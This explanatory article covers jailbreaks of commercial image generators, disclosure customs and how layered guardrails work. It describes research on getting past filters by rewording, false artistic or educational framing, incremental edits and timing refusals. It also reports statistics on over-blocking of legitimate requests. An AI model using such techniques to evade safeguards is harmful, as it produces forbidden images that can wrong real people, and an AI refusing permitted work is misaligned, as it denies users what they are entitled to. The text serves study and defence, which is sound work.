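# Jailbreaks of commercial image generators and how they are reported to developers

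## What counts as a jailbreak of an image generator, and what is coordinated disclosure?

An AI image generator makes or edits pictures from a written request, or prompt. The companies that sell these generators forbid certain pictures, such as sexual images of real people, and build guardrails to block them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a generator to produce a forbidden picture despite its guardrails. People who find jailbreaks have to decide whom to tell and how long to keep quiet. Most of the customs they can draw on come from software security, where the usual practice is coordinated disclosure. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company privately, leaves time for a fix, and then publishes.

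### How image generators work and who sells them

Developers train image generators on enormous collections of captioned pictures. In a diffusion model, a common design, the developer adds random noise to the training pictures and adjusts the model until it can estimate that noise and subtract it. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps, while a numerical encoding of the prompt steers every step towards pictures that match the words. Other systems generate the picture piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence. Both processes involve chance, so the same prompt usually produces a different picture each time. Neither process includes a list of forbidden content, so developers have to add prohibitions, partly through the model's training and partly through checks on the prompt and the finished picture.

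The largest products belong to general AI companies. OpenAI offers its generator in ChatGPT, in its coding agent Codex and through an API, a paid service that lets other companies' software use the model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which announced the November version, people make 4 billion images a week with these tools. Google builds its image models on Gemini, its general-purpose model family, and sells them as Nano Banana (Google DeepMind, *Nano Banana*). The newest, Nano Banana 3, appeared on 8 December 2026. Alessio and Segaran (2026) call it Google's most precise image model in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*. Meta has a generator inside Meta AI, and Schwartz (2026) tested it against its two main rivals in July in *I made Meta AI, ChatGPT, and Nano Banana 2 compete*. Midjourney's current models belong to its V8 series.

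Grok Imagine comes from the company formerly known as xAI, now the AI division of SpaceX. iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026) reported that the tool gained a new image model in August. In November, a Chinese news report, 界面新闻's *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026), said the company had cut about 60 staff from the tool, leaving only a few to keep it running. Users could still access it. Cuts of that size matter for disclosure because developers need staff to read jailbreak reports and fix the problems they describe.

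Other companies sell products built on these models. *6 Best AI Image Generators for Small Businesses in 2026* (Aviso, 2026) describes Adobe Firefly as a studio that combines several AI models. *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing, transparent backgrounds* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google is also putting that model into Adobe's and Figma's platforms. Google is then the developer, and Adobe or Figma is the deployer. A customer who gets a forbidden picture from such a product may have no way of knowing which company's model produced it or which company's filter failed to block it.

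### Three ways a forbidden picture can appear

Suppose a company sells a generator for children's party invitations, and its rules forbid clowns because some children are afraid of them.

A jailbreak is a crafted request that gets past an image generator's guardrail. For example, a product blocks a user's request for a clown, but produces a clown when the user rewords the request so that the check no longer detects that it asks for one.

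If the company wrote the rule but never built anything to enforce it, anyone can get a picture of a clown with a plain request. The picture still breaks the rule, but the user hasn't bypassed anything, so this is a missing guardrail rather than a jailbreak.

In another case, a parent makes an innocent request for a birthday cake on a table, and the system adds forbidden content, a clown standing behind the cake. The model tends to put clowns with birthday cakes because its training pictures included many parties with clowns.

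These cases need different repairs, although people can easily call them all jailbreaks. A company fixes a jailbreak by strengthening an existing check, but if a guardrail is missing, it must first decide to build one. A better prompt filter would not help the parent with the cake, whose prompt contained nothing to catch; the company would have to change the model or inspect the finished picture. Responsibility also differs, because the parent never wanted a clown and the jailbreaker worked to get one.

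A finder outside the company sees only the prompt and the picture, so the simplest way to tell a jailbreak from a missing guardrail is to submit both the crafted prompt and a plainly worded version of the same request. If the product blocks the plain version and allows the crafted one, some guardrail was in place. Outputs vary by chance, so one attempt at each is weak evidence.

### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident

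People who handle reports need terms that cover all of these cases. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI reporting systems and introduces a new one, defines four. The table paraphrases the definitions and applies them to the invitation company.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system | A reworded request produces a clown |
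| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a safety engineer's term | The generator tends to add clowns to party scenes |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident; a security professional's term for threats to software | An outsider can get past the clown check at will |
| Incident | A real-world event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation | An invitation with a clown on it reaches a frightened child |

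"Flaw" is the broadest of the four terms and covers the jailbreak, the missing guardrail and the unrequested clown. It requires neither malice nor actual harm. Because the policy may be implicit, something can count as a flaw even if the company has no written rule against it.

"Hazard" and "vulnerability" have the same core definition, and which word people use depends on their profession. The choice matters because bug bounties and disclosure deadlines were developed for vulnerabilities, and people still dispute whether a jailbreak is one.

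The definition of an incident includes policy violations that hurt nobody, so read literally, it could cover a tester who privately generates one forbidden picture. A software researcher can often demonstrate a weakness on a private machine with dummy data, but demonstrating a jailbreak of an image generator requires making a forbidden picture. If the picture shows a real person, making it may itself wrong that person.

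### Coordinated disclosure in software security

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw, such as a crafted message that can crash a phone and expose its contents, sends the details privately to the vendor, the company responsible for the software. The vendor acknowledges the report and then triages it, which means reproducing the problem, judging how serious it is and deciding how soon to deal with it. Engineers write a fix and release it to users. Finally, the vendor, the researcher or both publish an account of the problem, usually with a number from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The period of silence before publication is called the embargo. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes one further stage, persuading people to install the fix.

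CERT/CC is the best-known coordinator, an intermediary between finders and vendors. It is part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. A finder can turn to it when a vendor stops answering. *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, published by CERT/CC, explains that its staff try to verify the report, decide whether to accept the case and then try to reach the vendor. They typically share a draft of the public notice with both sides one to two weeks before it appears. A finder who asks for this help gives up some control, since CERT/CC makes the final decision on coordination and on what its website publishes.

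The length of the embargo has been disputed from the start. During the 1990s many researchers practised "full disclosure", releasing the details of a weakness to everyone at once so that users could protect themselves and vendors had to act. Vendors preferred silence until they had a fix. In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced a compromise on Bugtraq, a security mailing list. It would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected in Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", but conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both sides.

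CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still includes the 45-day rule. The disclosure date can change if the vulnerability is being actively exploited, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the problem requires a change to an established standard. In its current guide for finders, CERT/CC counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact the vendor and allows some negotiation.

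Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown weaknesses in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix them. Its members had previously let vendors set the timing for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months, while some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team now publishes technical details 30 days after a fix if the vendor meets the deadline, and at the deadline if not. A vendor can get a grace period if it commits to a fix within 14 days after the deadline. When attackers are already using the weakness, the deadline is seven days. No law or standard sets these numbers. VulnCheck, a security firm, allows 120 days in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and reserves the right to give its own customers details in the meantime.

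Google Project Zero counted 1,927 reports eligible for the grace period between February 2015 and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the extra 14 days. The team disclosed the remaining 60 without a patch. These figures suggest that vendors can usually meet a firm deadline. They are weaker evidence of what an unknown individual could achieve, because some vendors have put Project Zero's reports ahead of others that had no deadline, as the team acknowledges.

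The team defends publishing unfixed software weaknesses by pointing out that its reports typically describe one weakness in a chain, and that an attacker would need considerable further work to turn it into a usable attack. A successful jailbreak prompt, however, may need no further work.

### Where image jailbreaks fit badly

Project Zero's timetable depends on an identifiable event, the release of a fix. Software engineers can usually find the faulty lines of code, change them and rerun the original attack to confirm it fails. A jailbreak can't be traced to a faulty line, because the behaviour arises from the enormous set of numbers a model learns in training, and the filters around the generator are often trained models too. After receiving a report, a developer can block the reported wording, retrain a filter on similar examples or retrain the generator. Each measure makes the forbidden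 picture less likely for some range of requests, but a filter broad enough to catch every variation will also block harmless requests. The finder and the developer can therefore disagree in good faith about whether the flaw is fixed.

Users of ordinary software remain vulnerable until they install an update, and patches can stall between one vendor and the next, as Willis (2025) points out in announcing a Project Zero policy trial. The developer of an image generator has an easier task if it runs the model on its own servers, because it can change the model for every user at once. It can also replace the model before an embargo ends. Google brought Nano Banana 2.1 to its Google Pics product only a month before launching version 3, as Keverenge notes. Midjourney announced in *V8.1 is now the default model* that it would retire V8.0 in two weeks. A finder who waits 90 days may then have a report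 about a model that nobody can use, with no assurance that its successor behaves differently.

Triage is harder because the same prompt can produce different pictures each time. Suppose a crafted prompt produces a forbidden picture in 5% of attempts. A staff member who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. To confirm a repair with 95% confidence that the rate for that one prompt has fallen below 1%, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a forbidden picture. Small rates matter at commercial scale. If one picture in a million broke the rules, OpenAI's 4 billion pictures a week would include 4,000 that did.

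One technique may also work on several companies' products. Longpre and colleagues call such weaknesses universal flaws, and note that organisations don't forward the reports they receive by default, so the finder has to notify every affected company. Software security faced a similar problem with Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors from several manufacturers. Project Zero extended its disclosure deadline for them to 216 days, one of only ten extensions in 2,103 cases. The team otherwise avoids sharing reports beyond the responsible vendor, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

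Engineers could tell from a chip's design whether the processor weaknesses were likely to affect it. Nobody outside the companies can inspect the design of a commercial image generator, so a finder learns which products a jailbreak affects by trying it on each one. If one developer repairs its product quickly and publishes the details, people can use the same technique on the product of a competitor that has not yet responded.

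## How do commercial image generators block forbidden images?

Commercial image generators have guardrails at different points between the user's request and the finished picture. Outsiders know about them mostly from system cards, also called model cards, in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests. Independent experiments provide some of the details missing from these cards.

### One request, from account to picture

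The party-invitation product's rules forbid clowns. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a garden and asks for a clown beside the table.

The company can first check the user's account, which records past violations and perhaps the user's age, based on a stated birth date, an identity document or an estimate from behaviour. The company uses this information to decide whether to accept requests and which rules to apply. The check gives no warning about users with no history, and it cannot confirm who is using the account. Much of the record comes from earlier enforcement. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), an attempt to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in ChatGPT now leads to a warning, removal of the conversation and a 24-hour pause. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or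 a report to the authorities.

The prompt filter then examines the written request and either passes it on or refuses it. The simplest kind is a blocklist, a set of words that trigger automatic refusal. A blocklist containing "clown" might refuse a request for a picture of a clownfish, and would accept a description of a clown that never used the word. A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, can consider the whole sentence. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one that accepts text and pictures and returns a score for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag.

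OpenAI's image products used classifiers for this check in April 2026. By September they used a language model, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. A language model can apply a written policy directly, so the company can change a rule without collecting new examples. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, on one such model, says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, and that its reasoning can take a lot of time and computing power. No prompt filter can detect forbidden content that the image model adds unprompted.

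In a chat product, a language model may also handle the request before the image model does. It has access to the whole conversation and can refuse the request, pass it on or rewrite it, perhaps replacing the clown with a juggler in ordinary clothes. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of its Images 2.0 generator, which reasons about a request before making a picture, to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests with deliberately difficult prompts, 6.7% of the pictures from thinking mode broke the rules, compared with 22.0% from the standard mode. Both figures count pictures before any filter removed them. The language model still cannot predict exactly what picture the image model will produce from its wording.

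The image model produces a picture from the final text and the photograph. It has no separate step for allowing or refusing a request, but its training affects what it can draw. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in its training data, and Google also filters its datasets. It is hard to filter out everything because the datasets are enormous and the classifiers miss some pictures. Even if filtering removed every picture of a forbidden scene, a model might still be able to draw it by combining things it learned separately. For example, a model that has learned about clowns from circus pictures and about gardens from holiday pictures may be able to draw a clown in a garden. Researchers have not established how much filtering would prevent such combinations.

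An output classifier checks the finished picture, sometimes together with the prompt, to determine whether the user may see it. OpenAI uses a model that processes both text and pictures and reasons about its content rules. The same model checks the prompt and any uploaded photograph before generation starts. The output check is the last chance to block forbidden content that the prompt didn't request. But the picture doesn't show some of the facts that make it forbidden. A classifier may detect a woman in a swimsuit but be unable to tell whether she is a real person or agreed to the edit.

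Age presents a similar difficulty. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, some companies train child-safety classifiers on real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second method avoids training on material that is usually illegal to possess, but misses abuse that doesn't match those signals.

After delivery, automated systems and human reviewers can examine many requests together. A user who submits forty slightly different requests for a clown is easier to spot from the series than from any one request, and the company can then suspend the account or report the user. Companies also use hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded picture with a database of fingerprints of known abuse images. This is more useful for uploads than for outputs, because a newly generated picture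 has no match in the database. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes hash matching alongside a classifier for uncatalogued uploads. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from Runway, another seller of generative tools, describes the same combination, backed by permanent bans.

Monitoring cannot retrieve a picture that the user has already saved, but it can help establish where the picture came from. OpenAI now adds an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID, which may help someone identify which company's model made a forbidden picture.

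### What response times revealed about DALL·E

In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) inferred the structure of the filters in DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 by timing refusals. OpenAI had published little about these filters at the time, and has since retired both generators. Making a picture takes several seconds, so a refusal that arrives almost at once must come from a check on the text, while one that arrives when a picture would normally be ready probably comes from a check on the picture.

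DALL·E 2 refused certain words within a quarter of a second, which suggests a blocklist. It also refused altered spellings of those words, but more slowly and with less regular timing. The researchers concluded that a second filter caught what the blocklist missed, possibly by comparing a numerical encoding of the prompt with encodings of forbidden subjects.

DALL·E 3 took at least a second to refuse anything, while DALL·E 2's fastest refusal took 0.14 seconds. A language model rewriting the prompt first could explain the delay, but so could a slower early filter. Most refusals came within five seconds. A few came at around 12.5 seconds, just after the most common time for a finished picture, which suggests that a classifier checks the output. The same prompt sometimes passed and sometimes failed, which the researchers attributed to randomness in the language model.

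The language model mainly rewrote prompts to add detail, which improves the pictures, but it also acted as a guardrail. Villa and colleagues scored prompts with OpenAI's moderation classifier before and after rewriting. The median harm score fell by 84% across 33 adversarial English prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted.

Having two models process the same text also created a weakness, because the language model handled negation correctly but the image model largely ignored it. A text could therefore comply with the language model's rules and still lead to a picture of the thing it excluded. To measure the gap, the researchers used CLIP, an openly available encoder that converts text and pictures into comparable lists of numbers. CLIP gave a description and its negation almost the same encoding, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. The researchers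 suggested that this is probably because CLIP was trained on descriptions of pictures, which seldom mention what is absent.

The timings are good evidence that checks took place both before and after the picture was made, but weaker evidence of how each check worked. Villa and colleagues took some of the mechanisms from earlier research and OpenAI's documents, and they measured a public version of CLIP rather than the encoder inside DALL·E 3. The mismatch may also be absent from OpenAI's later generator, which *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes as part of the language model itself, so the system no longer has to pass text from one model to another.

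### What developers report about current systems

OpenAI now describes the order of its checks and publishes some results. For Images 2.5, it wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures and recorded whether the system made an acceptable picture, blocked the attempt or showed a forbidden picture. One version of the model, Sunburst, showed a forbidden picture for 1.09% of the prompts, and the other, Flare, for 1.41%. The older Images 2.0 did so for 1.64% on the same test. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

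The results for Sunburst vary widely by subject:

| Type of prompt | Acceptable picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |

Sexual prompts seldom produced an acceptable picture, so safety depended almost entirely on blocking, which nearly always worked. Prompts about wrongdoing usually produced an acceptable picture, but when they didn't, blocking was less reliable. Among prompts that produced no acceptable picture, the generators displayed a forbidden one for more than one in five of the wrongdoing prompts, compared with about one in 170 of the sexual prompts.

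The zero failure rate for extremism is weak evidence. The percentages in that row are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts. If the true failure rate were 7%, a test that size would show no failures about 6% of the time. OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply to a fixed set of prompts. A person trying to get past the filters can change the prompt after each refusal.

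Google has published less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the February card for the model sold as Nano Banana 2, lists dataset filtering, several kinds of safety training and filters in the product. For more on safety, it refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which reports relative changes in safety scores for text output. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* says only that the model performed "similar to or better than" its predecessor. None of the three cards reports what share of forbidden images any of the safeguards blocks.

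### How much a second filter adds

Suppose 1,000 forbidden requests reach a system with two filters. The first misses 5% of them, so 50 get past it. The second misses 10% of forbidden requests. If the filters' errors are independent, meaning that a request that got past the first is no more likely than any other forbidden request to get past the second, then the second misses 10% of those 50, and 5 requests get through.

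In practice, the two filters may miss some of the same requests, because they may have learned from similar examples or may enforce a policy with the same gap. The first filter misses 5% of the 1,000 forbidden requests, or 50. If the second filter misses 40% of those 50 instead of 10%, 20 requests get through instead of 5. If it misses all 50, it adds no protection, even though it would still catch 90% of the forbidden requests when tested alone.

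OpenAI's April figures for Images 2.0 can be used to check how much its layers overlap. The company generated pictures from adversarial prompts, and an automated judge assessed each picture ten times to decide whether it broke the rules. OpenAI then recorded which of the forbidden pictures each layer would have caught. The last row of the table is calculated from these results.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
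|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Expected misses if errors were independent | about 20 | about 56 |

In the standard mode, the image layer missed 87 pictures and the prompt layer missed 156. All 87 would have got through if the prompt layer had missed them too, and about 20 would have if the two layers' errors were independent. The actual number was 27, so the layers mostly failed on different pictures, and the second layer blocked almost as many as it would have if the errors were independent.

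That result holds for prompts that OpenAI chose in advance. An attacker needs to find only one of the few requests that both layers miss. In July, Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reported that the security firm Mindgard had got an altered prompt past OpenAI's text and output checks.

OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of outputs in the standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode were safe. These figures are higher than the 96.1% and 87.5% in the table because they include thousands of harmless pictures that no filter needed to catch. The two modes have similar results because, although the filters catch a smaller share of thinking mode's forbidden pictures, thinking mode makes fewer of them. In either mode, eight or nine of every 1,000 pictures from these adversarial prompts would have broken the rules and reached the user.

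### Missed violations and wrongful refusals

When a classifier returns a score, the company must choose a threshold above which to block. A lower threshold catches more forbidden pictures but also blocks more legitimate ones, which is called over-blocking.

Over-blocking can affect far more requests than there are violations, because most requests are legitimate. People make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools. If a company received that many requests and one in 1,000 were forbidden, it would receive 4 million forbidden requests a week. A filter that caught 95% of those and wrongly refused 1% of the rest would stop 3.8 million forbidden requests and refuse about 40 million legitimate ones, so more than nine refusals in ten would be mistakes. If a higher threshold halved the wrongful refusals but lowered the share of violations caught to 90%, the company would spare 20 million legitimate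 requests a week and let through another 200,000 forbidden ones.

Adding layers similarly blocks more legitimate requests, since each layer refuses some by mistake. If one filter refuses 2% of legitimate requests and the next refuses 3% of the remainder, about 49 in every 1,000 fail.

OpenAI (2025) measured this effect in the GPT-4o addendum by adding refusals from the chat model to its other safeguards. In one test, unsafe results fell from 4.5% to 2.9%, while refusals of acceptable requests rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. In an automated test, unsafe results fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, while refusals of acceptable requests rose from 10.1% to 17.0%. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report low rates of missed violations but give no comparable figures for acceptable requests, so readers cannot tell how much those systems over-block.

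People who sell clothes have complained about over-blocking. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user complained that the model refused to generate even sleepwear. Another user, who was trying to build a virtual fitting room, reported a similar problem. In a follow-up thread, *Nano Banana Pro*, someone in the lingerie and sleepwear trade said the tool, which they had used to reduce the need for photo shoots, still blocked neutral product pictures. These complaints don't show how common the problem is, because people whose requests succeed have little reason to post.

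A company can reduce over-blocking by setting a different threshold for each kind of harm, or by narrowing its rules. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator, its head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company would stop refusing whole sensitive subjects and focus its rules more narrowly on preventing real-world harm.

Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce one without increasing the other. OpenAI released a new CSAM classifier in November 2026. After evaluating it on pictures uploaded by users, OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer pictures than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the decision to publish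 evaluation details as rare in a field where platforms have relied on a few opaque classifiers.

Early results from outside OpenAI suggest that people still need to review the flags. Newsroom America reported that reviewers at fal, a platform that runs AI models for other companies, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. Some of the other 28% may have been innocent pictures. A company that sends flagged pictures to trained reviewers can tolerate false flags more easily than one that closes accounts automatically.

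## Why do the guardrails fail?

Each check in an image generator receives only part of the information that makes a picture forbidden. A forbidden picture gets through when no check receives the information that would reveal it, or when a check receives that information but misclassifies it. Developers can close many of these gaps, but this usually means also refusing some legitimate pictures.

### The prompt filter and the image model treat words differently

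Developers train a prompt filter on requests that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden, and an image model on captioned pictures, so the two models learn different things about language. In the party-invitation product, the filter might learn to detect requests that name clowns, while the image model learns to connect clowns with a much wider range of descriptions. Some of those descriptions will be unlike anything in the filter's examples, so the filter will pass them and the image model will draw a clown. Villa and colleagues described one such mismatch, over negation, in DALL·E 3.

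Adding a successful jailbreak's wording to a blocklist stops only that wording. According to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), OpenAI added safeguards in June against a type of prompt that Mindgard had tested, but Mindgard's researchers said that prompts with small changes still worked.

Some commercial checks may still depend on single words. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent harmful editing instructions to several image editors. OpenAI's system refused every attempt with one instruction but allowed 33% of attempts with another, although OpenAI's own moderation classifier had given both the same harm score. The researchers suspect that a particular word triggered the refusals, but two instructions are too few to confirm this.

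The most direct remedy is to check the finished picture, because a clown is recognizable whatever prompt produced it. The developer then pays to generate pictures that it blocks. It could instead retrain the prompt filter on prompts labelled by the pictures they produce, but the same prompt can produce different pictures. If a prompt produces a clown in 5% of attempts, a filter that blocks it prevents 19 acceptable pictures for every clown, whereas a perfect output classifier would block only the clown.

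### A legitimate setting changes what the rules allow

Most companies' rules make exceptions. OpenAI's policy for the GPT-4o image generator, for example, generally allowed violence in artistic and fictional contexts but tried to prevent photorealistic gore in some other contexts. OpenAI acknowledged in its addendum that harmful graphic violence was hard to distinguish clearly from violence for creative, educational or documentary purposes. A filter that enforces such a policy has to infer the purpose from the request, in which users can claim any purpose.

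Falsely claiming a legitimate purpose for an image works mainly against checks that consider context, such as language models. A blocklist ignores the claimed purpose, so it also refuses genuine requests, such as one for a museum poster that contains a blocked word. An output classifier can be fooled in the same way if its policy makes the same exceptions, since a picture in the style of a medical diagram may look like a medical diagram.

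*Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) describes five types of rewording that require no software or technical knowledge. Several place forbidden content in an artistic, educational or fashion setting. The researchers tried each type 150 times on Gemini, Grok, OpenAI's Sora and Alibaba's Qwen, and judged success using automated safety checkers and their own inspection. Between 49% and 74% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the system and the type of rewording.

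The study's highest success rate, 74.47%, comes from Stable Diffusion, an open model with few safeguards, so it doesn't describe a commercial product. The researchers counted a prompt as successful if Q16, an automated image checker, flagged at least one of four pictures. The rate also depends on the checker and the number of pictures counted. With another checker, the rate for the same type of rewording was 66.89%. When the researchers counted one picture per prompt instead of four, the rate with Q16 was 54.95%.

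Mustafa and colleagues argue that current filters detect explicit wording but miss what the context implies. Their results fit that explanation, but they worked from a general model of how companies arrange their filters and did not measure which layer each prompt got past.

Blocking every request that uses a given setting would refuse illustrators, nurses and teachers along with the people who imitate them. Even a moderate tightening can block many more acceptable requests, mostly those close to what the rules prohibit. On human testers' prompts about violence, abuse and hate, adding chat-model refusals to GPT-4o cut unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised refusals of acceptable requests from 8.3% to 20.5%. On prompts meant to resemble real use, the same change cut unsafe results only from 7.1% to 6.8% and raised wrongful refusals only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

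*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems on 1,800 harmless prompts that sound risky, such as violent scenes set in a video game, and 1,785 harmful ones. The systems that handled the harmful prompts most safely also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean an identical order. The guardrails around a model made a large difference. DALL·E 3 refused 88% of the harmless prompts about individuals' privacy through ChatGPT, but only 7.5% through the API. These systems are now old. The researchers also chose prompts that were likely to be refused, so ordinary users would have met far fewer refusals.

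Output checks can also miss pictures whose harm lies mostly in what people could do with them. A forged record or a cheerful poster with dangerous medical advice contains no nudity or blood. For *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 669 requests for such pictures. Eleven generators, including models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, refused an average of 2.45%. The researchers then gave 500 of the harmful pictures to five safety detectors, which caught between 1.6% and 44% of them from the picture alone. Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% this way and 43% when it also had the prompt.

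Zhu and colleagues did much better by replacing one general question about safety with several narrow ones. For each kind of misuse, a language model checked whether the picture had the relevant content, whether the harm was substantial and whether the design supported it. It also checked for context that made the picture harmless, such as a warning. This method caught 80.4% of the harmful pictures with a small model and 90.8% with a larger one. It wrongly flagged none of 200 harmless pictures of the same kinds, though a test of that size could easily miss an error rate of 1%. The method also needs more computing power because it makes an average of 1.57 model calls per picture instead of one.

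OpenAI has built a check of this sort for one subject, biology. It asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous biological substances, and a bioweapons expert judged a limited number of the results accurate enough to be useful. OpenAI then wrote a biological policy specifically for pictures and applied it to all inputs and outputs. It reports that the check performs about as well as its text equivalent but does not give the rates.

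### Harm builds up over several edits

Users of chat products can revise a picture one change at a time. Suppose each revision alters a detail of a figure, and only the last picture contains a clown. A prompt filter that checks each request separately never receives a request for a clown. The output classifier may still catch the last picture, but it is the only check left. If the user had requested the whole scene at once, the prompt filter might have caught it too.

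Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in *UniSAFE*. They wrote descriptions of 781 forbidden pictures and turned each into both a single written request and a series of edits. Three AI judges assessed the results, and their ratings closely matched human ratings on a sample. In both commercial systems, the series of edits produced harmful results more often than the single requests did, at 31.3% versus 26.4% for GPT-5 and 53.9% versus 44.0% for Gemini 2.5.

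In all eight open models that could perform both tasks, the edits produced harmful pictures less often than the single request. These models generated pictures whether or not the request was safe, so splitting it up had no benefit, and some may have failed to keep the scene consistent over several edits. The contrast supports the idea that the increase in harmful pictures from the commercial systems came from gaps in their filters, but only indirectly, because the open models also differ in how well they follow instructions.

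Combining harmless pictures can cause a similar failure. When Lee and colleagues gave the models two reference pictures and an instruction, each acceptable alone, 34.8% of GPT-5's results were harmful, the highest rate for any of its tasks. Gemini 2.5's rate was 43.5%, about the same as for a single written request, so combining pictures doesn't affect every model equally.

A company can't block the individual edits, because almost everyone who asks for them wants something harmless. It can instead have a language model review the whole conversation, or compare the latest picture with the first one. But an illustrator working on a horror novel might then be refused a minor change because of what came earlier. Lee and colleagues tested only harmful targets, so their results don't show how often that would happen. A review of the conversation also misses edits made outside the product, so the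 system has to judge a half-edited photograph from elsewhere like any other upload.

### The text check misses what an uploaded photograph means

An instruction to brighten a photograph is harmless as text, but whether the edit is acceptable depends on the photograph, which a text filter doesn't examine. To measure how much the photograph affects decisions, Yang and colleagues sent the same instructions with safe and unsafe pictures. They used 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, and nine instructions: three neutral, three asking the system to hide sensitive content, and three asking for something harmful.

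The table shows how often two commercial systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 mini, refused.

| Instruction | Picture | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Safe | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Neutral | Unsafe | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Hide sensitive content | Safe | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Hide sensitive content | Unsafe | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Harmful | Safe | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Harmful | Unsafe | 87.3% | 81.7% |

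Harmful wording led to refusals whatever the picture showed. With neutral wording, unsafe pictures raised the refusal rate by only about 14 to 16 percentage points. The systems' response to the picture was also crude, because they refused requests to hide sensitive content in an unsafe picture almost as often as requests for neutral changes. A user trying to cover up a wound could therefore be refused.

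Yang and colleagues recorded whether the system returned a picture, not how harmful it was. More than three-quarters of the neutral edits to unsafe pictures were allowed, but these were not necessarily all failures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about whether a company should refuse to brighten an unsafe photograph. The systems handled some subjects better than others. Gemini allowed 24.4% of all edits to unsafe sexual pictures, compared with 65.2% for safe pictures in the same category, possibly because researchers have worked on nudity detection for years.

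Refusing every upload that a classifier finds unsafe would block people who want to hide something in a photograph, and would still miss ordinary photographs that become harmful when edited. A better defence considers the photograph and the instruction together. OpenAI added such a check to Images 2.5, which is newer than the systems in the study, but did not publish a separate result for it. A combined check can still miss some harm because, as OpenAI noted in the GPT-4o addendum, some bullying would be apparent only to its target.

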